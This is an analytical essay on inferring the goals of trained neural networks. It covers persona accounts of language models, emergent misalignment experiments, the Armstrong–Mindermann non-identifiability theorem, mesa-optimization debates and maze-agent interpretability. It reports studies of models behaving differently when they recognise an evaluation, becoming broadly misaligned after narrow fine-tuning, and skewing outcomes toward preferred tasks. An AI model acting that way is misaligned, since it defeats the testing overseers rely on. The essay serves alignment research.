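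Marks and colleagues suggest that deep learning has an inductive bias towards reusing existing mechanisms, and so towards adapting a persona instead of building a new kind of agent. They compare this to evolution adapting the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. The argument is plausible, but it rests on an analogy and on the observation that most training examples for assistants are conversations a person could have. They don't measure how much easier reuse is. They also warn that reused features may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

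Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is. One difficulty comes from an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The prompt offered the model a pleasant task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails. It stopped partway through the user's turn, just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the prompt, it clearly favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while the pretrained model it came from gave both results about equal probability. So training after pretraining can affect text that is not in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues think this is compatible with several views, including that the Assistant's traits leak into other personas and that the network itself has acquired preferences.

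They also describe how a network could behave deceptively without simulating a deceptive character. Suppose training rewards a model for being knowledgeable but also for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might simulate a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics. Or it might switch, whenever the Olympics come up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case, an attributor who studied each character separately would find no dishonesty, because the dishonesty arises from the switch between characters.

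Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of later training could create more opportunities for agency that doesn't come from a persona, though they saw no clear sign of this during 2025. They write about their own company's models and rely partly on their experience with them, so their claim that the account predicts behaviour well needs independent tests. If they are right, language models differ from the yellow-line agents in a way that helps anyone trying to infer their goals, because descriptions that come naturally to people, such as "malicious" or "helpful", would also correspond to features the network uses.

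### Why narrow fine-tuning generalizes broadly

The best-studied test case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this effect disappeared. A model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved normally would also have fitted the training data, so something in how the model was trained favoured the broader change.

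In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) contrasts two explanations of why training on a narrow task changes behaviour broadly. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about the kind of author who would write them, much as in the persona selection model. On the accumulation account, the broad change is a by-product of optimization, because some of the parameter changes that serve the narrow task also affect other behaviour.

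There is good evidence that the change uses features related to character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, identified a "toxic persona" feature in a model's internal activity. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less so. The misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, so it can't be only a loss of that training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. By strengthening single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers in normal models to as much as 62%. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

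Nadaf identified persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model read the same responses after two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious, and derived a few directions from the difference in its internal activity. These directions overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects, including code and sport. Removing them from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

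Removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour, which weakens the result's apparent support for the inference account. The result doesn't show that a model can learn the narrow task alone when the persona is unavailable. Nadaf's fine-tuning on code also failed to reproduce the original contrast. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for models trained on the educational version. The inference account gets better support from his finding that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misalignment than his controls could explain. The account predicts this because bad advice on several subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser. The study is by one independent researcher and tested one model.

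Another possibility is that the general solution is easier to reach than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite earlier measurements of efficiency and stability that support this. To test whether a different path through training could lead to a narrower result, they fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but gave better-aligned answers elsewhere. On their largest sets of questions, the biggest advantage was only about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. The path made little difference for this model and dataset, though the team tried only a few ways of changing it.

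Nadaf found no degenerate direction, along which the parameters could move with little increase in loss, though one might expect the broad solution to lie along one if it is more stable. The loss rose as the square of the distance along the persona directions, as it did along random ones, and about seven times as steeply in total. This need not contradict the earlier measurements, since Nadaf examined the surroundings of the original model, while the earlier work compared the narrow and general solutions that fine-tuning can reach. But it counts against the simplest explanation, that the persona changes because changing it barely raises the loss.

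The persona account also has trouble explaining why harmless data can cause damage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers posted online. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too, and good answers are hardly evidence of a bad character. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep personas apart. They had models from four families play 100 different people and answer a morality questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5. The share of extreme answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 19% to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

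Repeated answers to the same question in the same role also became less consistent in all four families. If fine-tuning makes every character less stable, as well as replacing one character with another, then even a correct description of the new character will predict less of the model's behavior.

### The recipe and the individual network

An attributor can ask what a recipe tends to produce or what one finished network computes. The learner's distribution answers the first question and gives only a starting point for the second. Let T be the results of testing the finished network. Bayes' rule gives

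P(f | S, T) = P(T | f) × P(f | S) / P(T | S).

If the network always gives the same output for the same input, P(T | f) is 1 for functions that agree with the results and 0 for all others. Each test then rules out functions just as the training data did.

Even when results are noisy, a few tests can outweigh a confident prior. Suppose a training recipe produces coin-seekers 99% of the time and "go right" agents 1% of the time. In levels with a displaced coin, a coin-seeker misses the coin 5% of the time and a "go right" agent misses it 80% of the time. Each miss therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "go right" by 16. The probability of "go right" is 14% after one miss, 72% after two, and 98% after three. An attributor who started at 50% would also be nearly certain by then.

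Tests cannot change the relative odds of networks that all pass them, so the prior still sets those odds, just as more ordinary CoinRun levels could not change the odds between "get the coin" and "go right". Suppose 79% of runs produce networks that are safe everywhere, 20% produce networks that fail some test, and 1% produce networks that pass every possible test but behave dangerously in a situation nobody can create in a test. A network that passes all the tests belongs to the last group with probability 1/80, or 1.25%. Testing has slightly raised the probability of hidden danger, from 1% to 1.25%, because it eliminated only the networks with visible faults, and more tests of the same kind will never lower it.

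The prior also determines how much we can learn from a test about other situations. Under a uniform prior over goals, watching a mouse in a thousand mazes gives no information about what it will do in the next one. If the prior is instead based on personas, seeing a model give malicious medical advice raises the probability that it will give malicious answers about money. Someone who infers goals using the persona prior can learn a lot from a few tests, but will be wrong if the training recipe often produces models that misbehave on only one subject.

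Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on documents stating that it adds type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated. Someone who saw its code only in evaluations it could recognize could not have distinguished it from a model that always writes type hints, but reading the training documents would have given them good reason to suspect that it left the hints out in ordinary use.

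## Why knowing the whole function still leaves the goal open

Suppose an attributor knew a network's output for every possible input, including inputs that nobody can set up in a test. The extrapolation gap would disappear, because the attributor would know what a coding model does when nobody is evaluating it and which way a maze agent turns in every maze. The decomposition gap would remain, and a theorem about inferring human preferences shows how large it is.

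### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine could work out what people want by watching what they do. Because people make systematic mistakes, the machine has to infer both a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner h, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and errors. A pair (h, R) is *compatible* with a policy f if h(R) = f. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the machine already knows f completely, so further watching can't help.

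Their first theorem is that for every policy f and every reward function R, some planner h satisfies h(R) = f. The proof uses a planner that returns f whatever reward function it receives. Knowing the whole policy therefore rules out no reward functions, only planners that could never produce f.

A mouse comes to a junction with cheese on one side, and always turns towards the cheese. The cheese can be on the left or the right, and the mouse can turn either way in each case, so there are four possible policies. There are also three possible reward functions, since the mouse may like cheese, dislike it or not care. A planner assigns one policy to each reward function, which makes 4³ = 64 possible planners. For each reward function, 16 of these planners produce a mouse that always turns towards the cheese. An attributor who considers all planners equally likely, whatever the reward, therefore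 learns nothing about the reward from the mouse's behaviour.

Three of the 48 compatible pairs are easy to describe.

| Mouse | Reward for turning towards the cheese | Reward for turning away | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cheese-lover | 1 | −1 | Take the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational cheese-hater | −1 | 1 | Take the action with the lowest reward |
| Indifferent mouse | 0 | 0 | Turn towards the cheese, whatever the reward |

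The three mice turn the same way at every junction, including ones nobody will ever build. No behavioural experiment can distinguish them, and the predictive criterion gives no reason to prefer one description to another. Most people would choose the cheese-lover without hesitation because of what they already believe about animals, such as that they usually like the food they seek out.

### Why simplicity doesn't single out the right pair

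Similar pairs exist for any policy. Let R_f give 1 to the action that f takes in each state and 0 to every other action, much like the made-to-measure utility function that fits any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs:

- a planner that always returns f, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_f;
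- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_f.

In each pair, one half contains the entire policy and the other almost nothing. At a single junction, the greedy pair is practically the same as the cheese-lover. They differ in a larger maze, where the mouse might enter a dead end. We could sensibly say that it wants the cheese but navigates badly. But under R_f, the mouse gets its full reward for entering the dead end, so it has made no mistake.

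An obvious remedy is to prefer the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, K, and show that this doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs:

1. Any compatible pair gives f when one applies h to R. A short program can do this, so K(f) ≤ K(h, R) + c₁.
2. Another short program turns f into any of the degenerate pairs, so K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(f) + c₂.
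3. Therefore K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(h, R) + c₁ + c₂, for every compatible pair.

The degenerate pairs are thus at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much someone will pay for a product, and a reasonable planner for that person would have to specify how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so a reasonable pair contains information about whoever is judging the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

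Armstrong and Mindermann present this second claim as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their case. A reasonable pair can be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the policy. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would need a program for f and a few extra instructions. One reply is that a reasonable pair also determines how far each choice falls short of the best one, and nobody knows a short way to calculate that from a person's policy alone. This reply is plausible for people but less so for simple artificial agents. The shortest description of a mouse that finds the cheese efficiently in every maze may well be a search procedure with cheese as its target.

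The problem of opposite rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture. For any planner h, let −h be the planner that treats each reward function as h would treat its negative, so that (−h)(R) = h(−R). Then (−h)(−R) = h(R) = f. So for every reasonable pair (h, R), the pair (−h, −R) is also compatible but has the opposite reward, and the two descriptions differ by only a couple of minus signs.

Even a couple of minus signs could matter under a prior that favours short descriptions, but the prior would favour the cheese-lover only in a language where "maximize" is shorter than "minimize". It would favour the cheese-hater if "minimize" were shorter, and neither if the two commands were the same length.

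Penalizing slow programs doesn't help much either. The indifferent planner never examines the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. An attributor could require the planner and the reward to have similar lengths, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a planner could then be indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest, dividing the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

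### Milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning already knew that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function, even if the agent acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate a theorem by Ng and Russell that describes exactly which reward functions remain. In this version, rewards depend only on the state. Let P_f contain the probabilities of moving between states under policy f, let P_a contain those for action a, and let γ be the discount on future reward. The long-term values of the states to an agent that follows f are V = (I − γP_f)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

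(P_f − P_a)V ≥ 0.

In other words, no alternative action leads, on average, to states with higher value. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, since V is then zero too.

Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is the choice of units, which is harmless. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The second arises because one environment may not offer the choices that would reveal a preference. An experimenter can remove it by changing the environment, as a psychologist might watch a mouse in several mazes.

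For example, suppose a mouse's reward is 1 for cheese, 0 for an empty box, and somewhere in between for water. One path always leads to water, while the other leads to cheese with probability x and otherwise to the empty box. If an optimal mouse switches paths at x = 0.4, water is worth 0.4 to it. Each trial can halve the remaining range, so seven trials narrow the value to within 1/128. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of environments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. The proof excludes an agent with zero reward, because it may behave in any way.

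*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour unchanged. One example is *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, for some function Φ of the state. It might reward a mouse for approaching the cheese and penalise it for moving away. These added rewards and penalties cancel along any route except for a term that depends on where the mouse starts, so they don't change which route is best.

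Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that make random errors. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's advantage over the best available action and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. Its mistakes reveal how much better one option is than another. If a mouse chooses cheese over an empty box 88% of the time, β times the difference in advantage is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. With β = 1, cheese is better by 2 units. But if the attributor allows β to be negative, β = −1 fits equally well, and cheese is *worse* by 2 units. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by assuming that β is positive and known. Without this assumption about the planner, the attributor can't rule out that the mouse hates cheese.

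Even with a known planner, the ambiguity can matter if the environment changes. Suppose that pressing a lever brings cheese half the time and nothing otherwise. The mouse's policy depends only on the average reward for pressing, so rewards of 1 for cheese and 0 for nothing fit the policy as well as 0 and 1, or 10 and −9. If the lever starts to deliver cheese every time, the average reward becomes 1, 0 or 10, depending on which reward function is correct. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. An attributor who infers a reward function in one environment may therefore have almost no basis for using it to predict how an agent would plan in another.

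Changing the environment can resolve some of these ambiguities, but not the one between the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater, because Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

### The matched prior fixes only one factor

The theorem has a consequence for the proposal to match the attributor's prior to the learner's distribution. This consequence is an inference from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which concerns human policies and not networks trained by gradient descent. If the training data S affect the attributor's opinion of a planner and reward only through the function f, then

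P(h, R | S) = Σ P(f | S) × P(h, R | f),

where the sum runs over all functions. The first factor is the learner's distribution, and the second describes how the attributor divides each function into a planner and a goal. Since any pair produces just one function, only one term of the sum is not zero. For the cheese-lover and the cheese-hater, which produce the same function, the first factor cancels:

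P(lover | S) / P(hater | S) = P(lover | f) / P(hater | f).

An inductive bias over functions therefore can't change the odds between them, however strong it is or however accurately the attributor has measured it.

Suppose 70% of training runs produce a mouse that always turns towards the cheese and 30% produce one that always goes to a corner. Three attributors know these frequencies, and none thinks the corner-seeking mouse wants cheese. They differ only in how they interpret the cheese-seeking mouse.

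| Attributor | Lover | Hater | Indifferent | Probability that the next mouse wants cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes competence | 98% | 1% | 1% | 68.6% |
| Treats the three pairs equally | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| Assumes perversity | 1% | 98% | 1% | 0.7% |

All three make the same forecasts of behaviour, with an expected loss of 0.88 bits per mouse. The range could be even wider, because someone might say that the corner-seeking mouse also wants cheese but believes the cheese is always in the corner. That could raise the highest figure from 68.6% to 98.6%. The earlier CoinRun forecasts avoided this problem because "go right" and "get the coin" named kinds of behaviour. Treating them as goals adds the assumption that the agent is reasonably good at getting what it wants.

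Training rewarded the mouse for reaching cheese, so an attributor might argue that S should also appear in the second factor. That is legitimate, but it requires a rule for inferring goals from training rewards. The simplest such rule is that a network wants whatever training rewarded, which implies that the CoinRun agent wanted coins even as it ran past them. A better rule might exist, but the learner's distribution over functions doesn't contain it.

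Another possible objection is that the theorem's scope is too narrow. Rohin Shah republished Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, with a note for machine-learning researchers. He cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to every form of *regularization* (penalties and other techniques that engineers use to favour simpler solutions), though he finds it suggestive. The two-factor argument doesn't need this extension, because a penalty on functions changes P(f | S) but equally affects every pair that produces the same f.

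A reader commenting below the essay questioned how much the result matters in practice, because nobody knows a person's policy perfectly and anyone inferring a reward function would be uncertain anyway. This is fair when little behaviour is known. But testing reduces the attributor's uncertainty about f without changing the odds between pairs that produce the same f. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong made the related argument that unsupervised learning can never recover an agent's preferences.

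### Assuming that the agent is rational

The usual remedy is to assume a particular planner. Assuming that the mouse takes whichever action best serves its goal rules out the cheese-hater and the indifferent planner, leaving only the milder ambiguities. This assumption doesn't make the forecasts worse, because every compatible pair of planner and goal predicts the same behaviour.

Goals are hard to infer because real agents make mistakes. The maze-solving mouse studied by Mini and colleagues failed to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. If the mouse is perfectly rational, it must have wanted something else each time it failed, and its goal becomes as complicated as its policy. Random errors don't explain the failures well either, because distances in the maze helped predict which way the mouse would go. Anyone attributing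 a goal to the mouse has to decide which of these patterns are preferences and which are faults in the planner.

Simplicity is a poor guide to that decision. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* notes that full rationality is a simpler model of a person than a realistic mixture of preferences and biases. Some wrong models fall between these two in complexity, such as an almost fully rational person whose one bias runs in the opposite direction to the real one.

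A reader of Armstrong's essay argued that a few obvious assumptions would be enough. He had picked up a knife in the kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which he considered enough evidence to reject the idea that he is anti-rational. Armstrong replied that particular bad candidates are easy to exclude, but many others remain that are simpler than the right one. He said that excluding them all would amount to specifying the right answer by hand. The reader answered that each test excludes a large class of reward functions rather than just one. Neither of them had a list of assumptions that would settle it.

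A comment on *reward learning summary*, a short outline of the same research, proposes a more systematic assumption. It scores each planner by the average reward it would get if its reward function were chosen at random, and treats planners with higher scores as more probable. Suppose a mouse has two options, each with a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A rational planner gets 1/3 on average, an anti-rational one gets −1/3 and one that ignores the reward gets 0. If a planner's probability is proportional to e^(10 × score), and the three reward functions are equally likely, then the probability is 96.4% for the rational cheese-lover, 3.4% for the indifferent mouse and 0.1% for the anti-rational cheese-hater.

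The comment calls this an "evolutionary prior", because planners that are good at getting rewards are more likely to exist. That reasoning is weaker for a network trained on only one task. Such training favours networks that do well at that task, whether or not they contain a planner that could pursue anything else. The factor of 10 is also arbitrary, and nothing in the mouse's behaviour could correct it.

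### Borrowing a language from the network

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their simplicity result fails in some programming languages. For example, a language could represent the reasonable pair by the single symbol 0 and require enormous programs for all other pairs. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations have short programs. These operations include applying a planner to a reward function, reversing the signs of both, and turning a policy into R_f. How short these programs must be is still a matter of intuition.

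Simplicity depends on language, but replacing the programmer's language with the network's own doesn't show which goal the network has. The learner's distribution supplies a kind of language, in which more probable functions have shorter codes. The lover, the hater and the indifferent mouse all have the same function, which always turns towards the cheese, so they share one code and none is simpler than the others in this language.

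Some systems do come divided into a goal and a way of pursuing it. The minimax program for noughts and crosses takes the rules of the game as an input, so its programmer has separated what counts as winning from the search for good moves. Nobody makes that division by hand in an ordinary trained network. A language model might have learned from human writing how people attribute goals, and might use the same conventions. Armstrong and Mindermann think that people must share such conventions, which they call *normative assumptions*, since people often agree about what others want. Someone inferring a network's goals could borrow these conventions from a language model, but they would describe how people interpret behaviour, and might not describe how the network produces its own.

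### Looking at the weights

The theorem's observer sees only behaviour, but someone inferring a network's goals may also have its parameters. Many parameter settings can compute the same function in different ways, so the parameters contain information that the function doesn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate what such information could add with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls instead of folding against a very confident opponent, Bob. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is *below* one half. The first program seems to aim at winning money, and the second at letting Bob win. The example is imperfect because the programs would play other hands differently, so watching more hands could distinguish them. Reading the code also helps only if variables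 with names like "chance of winning" represent what their names suggest, and a network's weights have no names.

In his talk, Armstrong presented a diagram of an agent in which observations update separate modules for knowledge and preferences, which together determine its actions. Without the labels, the diagram doesn't show which module is which. Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, objected that a preference is more than just something in the head that affects decisions. Armstrong agreed, and said that every further assumption about what preferences are like rules out many interpretations, but that the assumptions in his diagram were far from enough.

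Armstrong's essay gives an even simpler case. An agent keeps pressing one button until an outside observer presses a switch, then keeps pressing a second button. That is its full algorithm. The switch may have overridden the agent's desire to press the first button, freed it to press the second as it had always wanted, or changed which button it enjoys pressing. We can't determine which description is correct from the algorithm alone.

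The weights do offer one kind of evidence that behaviour can't. A planner is a function of the reward, but watching an agent shows what its planner does with only one reward function. Suppose an attributor finds that the mouse's network stores a number for each object and has a separate part that plans a route to the object with the highest number. If the attributor raises the number for water above the number for cheese, and the mouse then takes efficient routes to water in every maze, this counts strongly against the indifferent planner, which would have kept seeking cheese.

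The edit doesn't rule out the cheese-hater, because one can still say that the stored numbers measure dislike and that the mouse seeks what it dislikes most. But this disagreement seems to be only about which sign to give the numbers, and the attributor can settle it by convention. Whether a planner responds to the stored numbers or ignores them is a more substantial difference. A network that had memorized the right turn for every position in every maze would compute the same function as the original mouse, but it would contain no such numbers to edit.

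## Whether training selects an internal representation of a goal

A mouse that plans its routes and a mouse that has memorized every turn can compute the same function, so we can't tell them apart using the learner's distribution over functions. But training produces parameter settings, and it might reach settings that implement a planner far more often than settings that implement a table of turns. Someone inferring the network's goals who knew of such a bias could use it to choose between the two descriptions, even though no behavioural test can separate them.

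The two-factor argument about planner-reward pairs assumed that the training data S affect the attributor's view of the planner h and the reward R only through the function. To relax this assumption, let A be the *algorithm*, the step-by-step procedure by which a network computes its function. The attributor can then calculate

P(h, R | S) = Σ P(A | S) × P(h, R | A),

where the sum runs over algorithms. Suppose that 90% of the training runs that yield a perfect cheese-seeker produce a planner with an editable number for each object, and 10% produce a table. An attributor who thinks that only the planner wants cheese can say, before opening a particular network, that it has a 90% chance of wanting cheese. The sign of the stored numbers is still a matter of convention.

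### What would count as an internal goal

The *realist claim* is that some trained networks contain an identifiable component that represents what the network pursues, and that other components use it to choose actions. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith's description of a strong form of this arrangement, in which a "goal slot" holds the goal and a separate "goal-achieving engine" pursues it. Changing the contents of the slot immediately redirects the engine.

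A thermostat's dial is a simple goal slot, because turning it changes the temperature that the rest of the device works to reach. A table of memorized turns has no goal slot, because giving it a new goal would mean rewriting its entries one by one. A single network with a goal slot would establish the realist claim. But someone attributing goals to a network also needs to know how often a given training recipe produces a goal slot and how much of the network's behaviour depends on it.

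### The argument from compression

The best-known reason to expect such a component comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, quotes the relevant passage in order to dispute it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, because the right action varies greatly from one situation to another.
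2. A general search procedure with a short objective can generate this behaviour from a much shorter description than a separate rule for every situation.
3. Training favours short descriptions.
4. Training on such tasks therefore tends to produce a search procedure with an explicitly represented objective.

Hubinger and colleagues call a network of this kind a *mesa-optimizer*. A search program can take far fewer bits to describe than a table of moves. For example, a mouse might have four possible moves in a maze with 100 open squares, where the cheese can be on any square. A table that stores a move for each pair of mouse and cheese positions needs 2 bits per pair, or 100 × 99 × 2 = 19,800 bits for one maze and about 20 million for a thousand. A program that searches outward from the mouse until it reaches the cheese might take 5,000 bits, however many mazes there are.

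John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues that the recursive structure of problems also favours search. A mouse may have to reach a gap in a wall before it can reach the cheese. A procedure that accepts either the gap or the cheese as its target can handle both tasks, which is a reason to expect a compact network to contain a slot for the target instead of a single built-in goal.

Few people would dispute that some tasks require complex behaviour. It is less certain that search is the shortest way to describe that behaviour, because a lookup table isn't the only alternative. In CoinRun, "go right and avoid obstacles" is a short rule that works without search. Search is likely to have the shortest description only where the environment has few regularities that allow such simple rules.

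The evidence that training favours short descriptions is also insufficient to support the argument. Valle Pérez et al. and Mingard et al. measured how well a network's list of outputs compresses. A planner and a lookup table with identical outputs would get identical scores, so these experiments can't show which of the two training favours.

### The cost of search

Vendrov points out that Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it at random until it is in order. Its description is very short, but sorting ten different items takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

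A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov imagines limits of 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Gradient descent adjusts the parameters to get the best approximate answers within those limits, and any computation used for comparing candidates is unavailable for improving the policy directly. In the maze example, a search that advances one square per step couldn't trace a route longer than 50 squares, while looking up a memorized turn takes the same time for any route.

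Vendrov also doubts that gradient descent favours short descriptions strongly enough to make up for this disadvantage. Programmers favour short programs because their time costs more than the computer's, and evolution favours short descriptions because the instructions have to fit into a genome. Large networks have far more parameters than they need and face no such limit. In the discussion below his essay, Vendrov suggests that gradient descent instead favours functions with a small *norm*, a mathematical measure of size that differs from description length.

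This is a good objection to predicting search from description length alone, but it doesn't refute the realist claim. Vendrov uses "search" to mean a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best. He accepts that training might produce other goal-directed mechanisms, including ones that compare the current state with a desired state, as a thermostat does. He also thinks training could favour search in environments with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

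Wentworth uses "search" for any general process that takes in a problem and returns a plan, even if it evaluates very few candidates, so part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. *Searching for Search* acknowledges that researchers don't have a clear definition of search and have very little idea which algorithms to expect in neural networks.

### Belrose and Pope's case against goal realism

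Belrose and Pope use the term *goal realism* for the stronger view that goals are "explanatorily fundamental", meaning that a system has a true goal that comes before its behaviour and explains it. They defend *goal reductionism*, which treats talk of goals as a way of categorizing patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and people may or may not choose to summarize the result as a goal.

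Belrose and Pope argue that goal slots are inefficient. Engineers generally get better results by training a whole network for one task than by assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. Belrose and Pope quote Beren Millidge, who says that a system flexible enough to pursue any goal has to keep information that matters only for other goals, and can't use shortcuts that suit its current one. A critic replied that a system trained as a whole can still develop modules, as organisms did when evolution shaped them as wholes and they became very modular.

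Belrose and Pope also argue that even an explicit inner objective might not be the goal that best describes a system's behaviour. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate several plans for an operation. A second network estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends on which plans the language model tends to generate, as well as on the second network's estimates.

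Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, and this plan always gets the lowest estimate. With N = 10, the system will choose it about 0.1% of the time. With N = 100,000, it will choose it almost every time. Belrose and Pope expect more search to produce plans like this one, which exploit flaws in the scoring, rather than creative schemes for avoiding lawsuits. So an attributor can't predict the system's behaviour from its objective alone. The objective still matters, though, because the system would pick different plans if the second network estimated blood loss instead.

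Another of Belrose and Pope's arguments concerns how precise a goal can be. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. If small black dots in the air are usually flies, a frog that snaps at dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't favour one target over the other, and considered this a problem for the theory. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in denying that the frog has a perfectly determinate inner goal. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behaved suitably in the situations they were likely to encounter.

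This is a reasonable answer to Fodor, but someone attributing a goal often wants to predict behaviour in unlikely situations. An experimenter could throw black pellets to see whether the frog snaps at them, just as Koch and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun. The result would show more of the frog's function, whether or not the frog has a precise inner goal.

Belrose and Pope add that a goal can't change without a change in behaviour in some possible situation, and that a change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. However, a difference in organization can have practical consequences even between networks that compute the same function. For example, changing one number could send the planning mouse to water but not the mouse with the table. The critic also noted that a reductionist could reduce goals to an internal mechanism instead of to behaviour.

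The same critic argued that goal slots would appear for the same reasons large networks generalize. If training finds compact solutions because they occupy large regions of parameter space, and general-purpose search is a compact way to solve many problems, training should tend to find search as well.

This whole reply depends on whether search is compact for a neural network. The critic admitted that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to make the argument formal, and doubted, with low confidence, that search is compact in current architectures. The critic also thought that, on goal realism in general, Belrose and Pope were probably mostly right about language models but wrong about humans.

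### Inside the maze agent

*Interpretability* research studies what a network's internal activity represents and how the network uses it. In 2023, Mini and colleagues looked for internal goals in the mouse that had trained with cheese near the top-right corner. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. The team inspected these channels and found 11 that tracked the cheese's position.

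They then ran the network in one maze while replacing the values of these 11 channels with those from another maze. This changed the mouse's most probable move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

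The team could also redirect the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. When they set a number in one channel to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. To measure control, the team took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to each chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Placing actual cheese on the square had a stronger effect, which suggests that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they didn't find.

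In another experiment, the researchers recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this change from the activity made the mouse less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit made the mouse more likely to head for the top-right corner, and neither edit weakened the other when both were applied at once.

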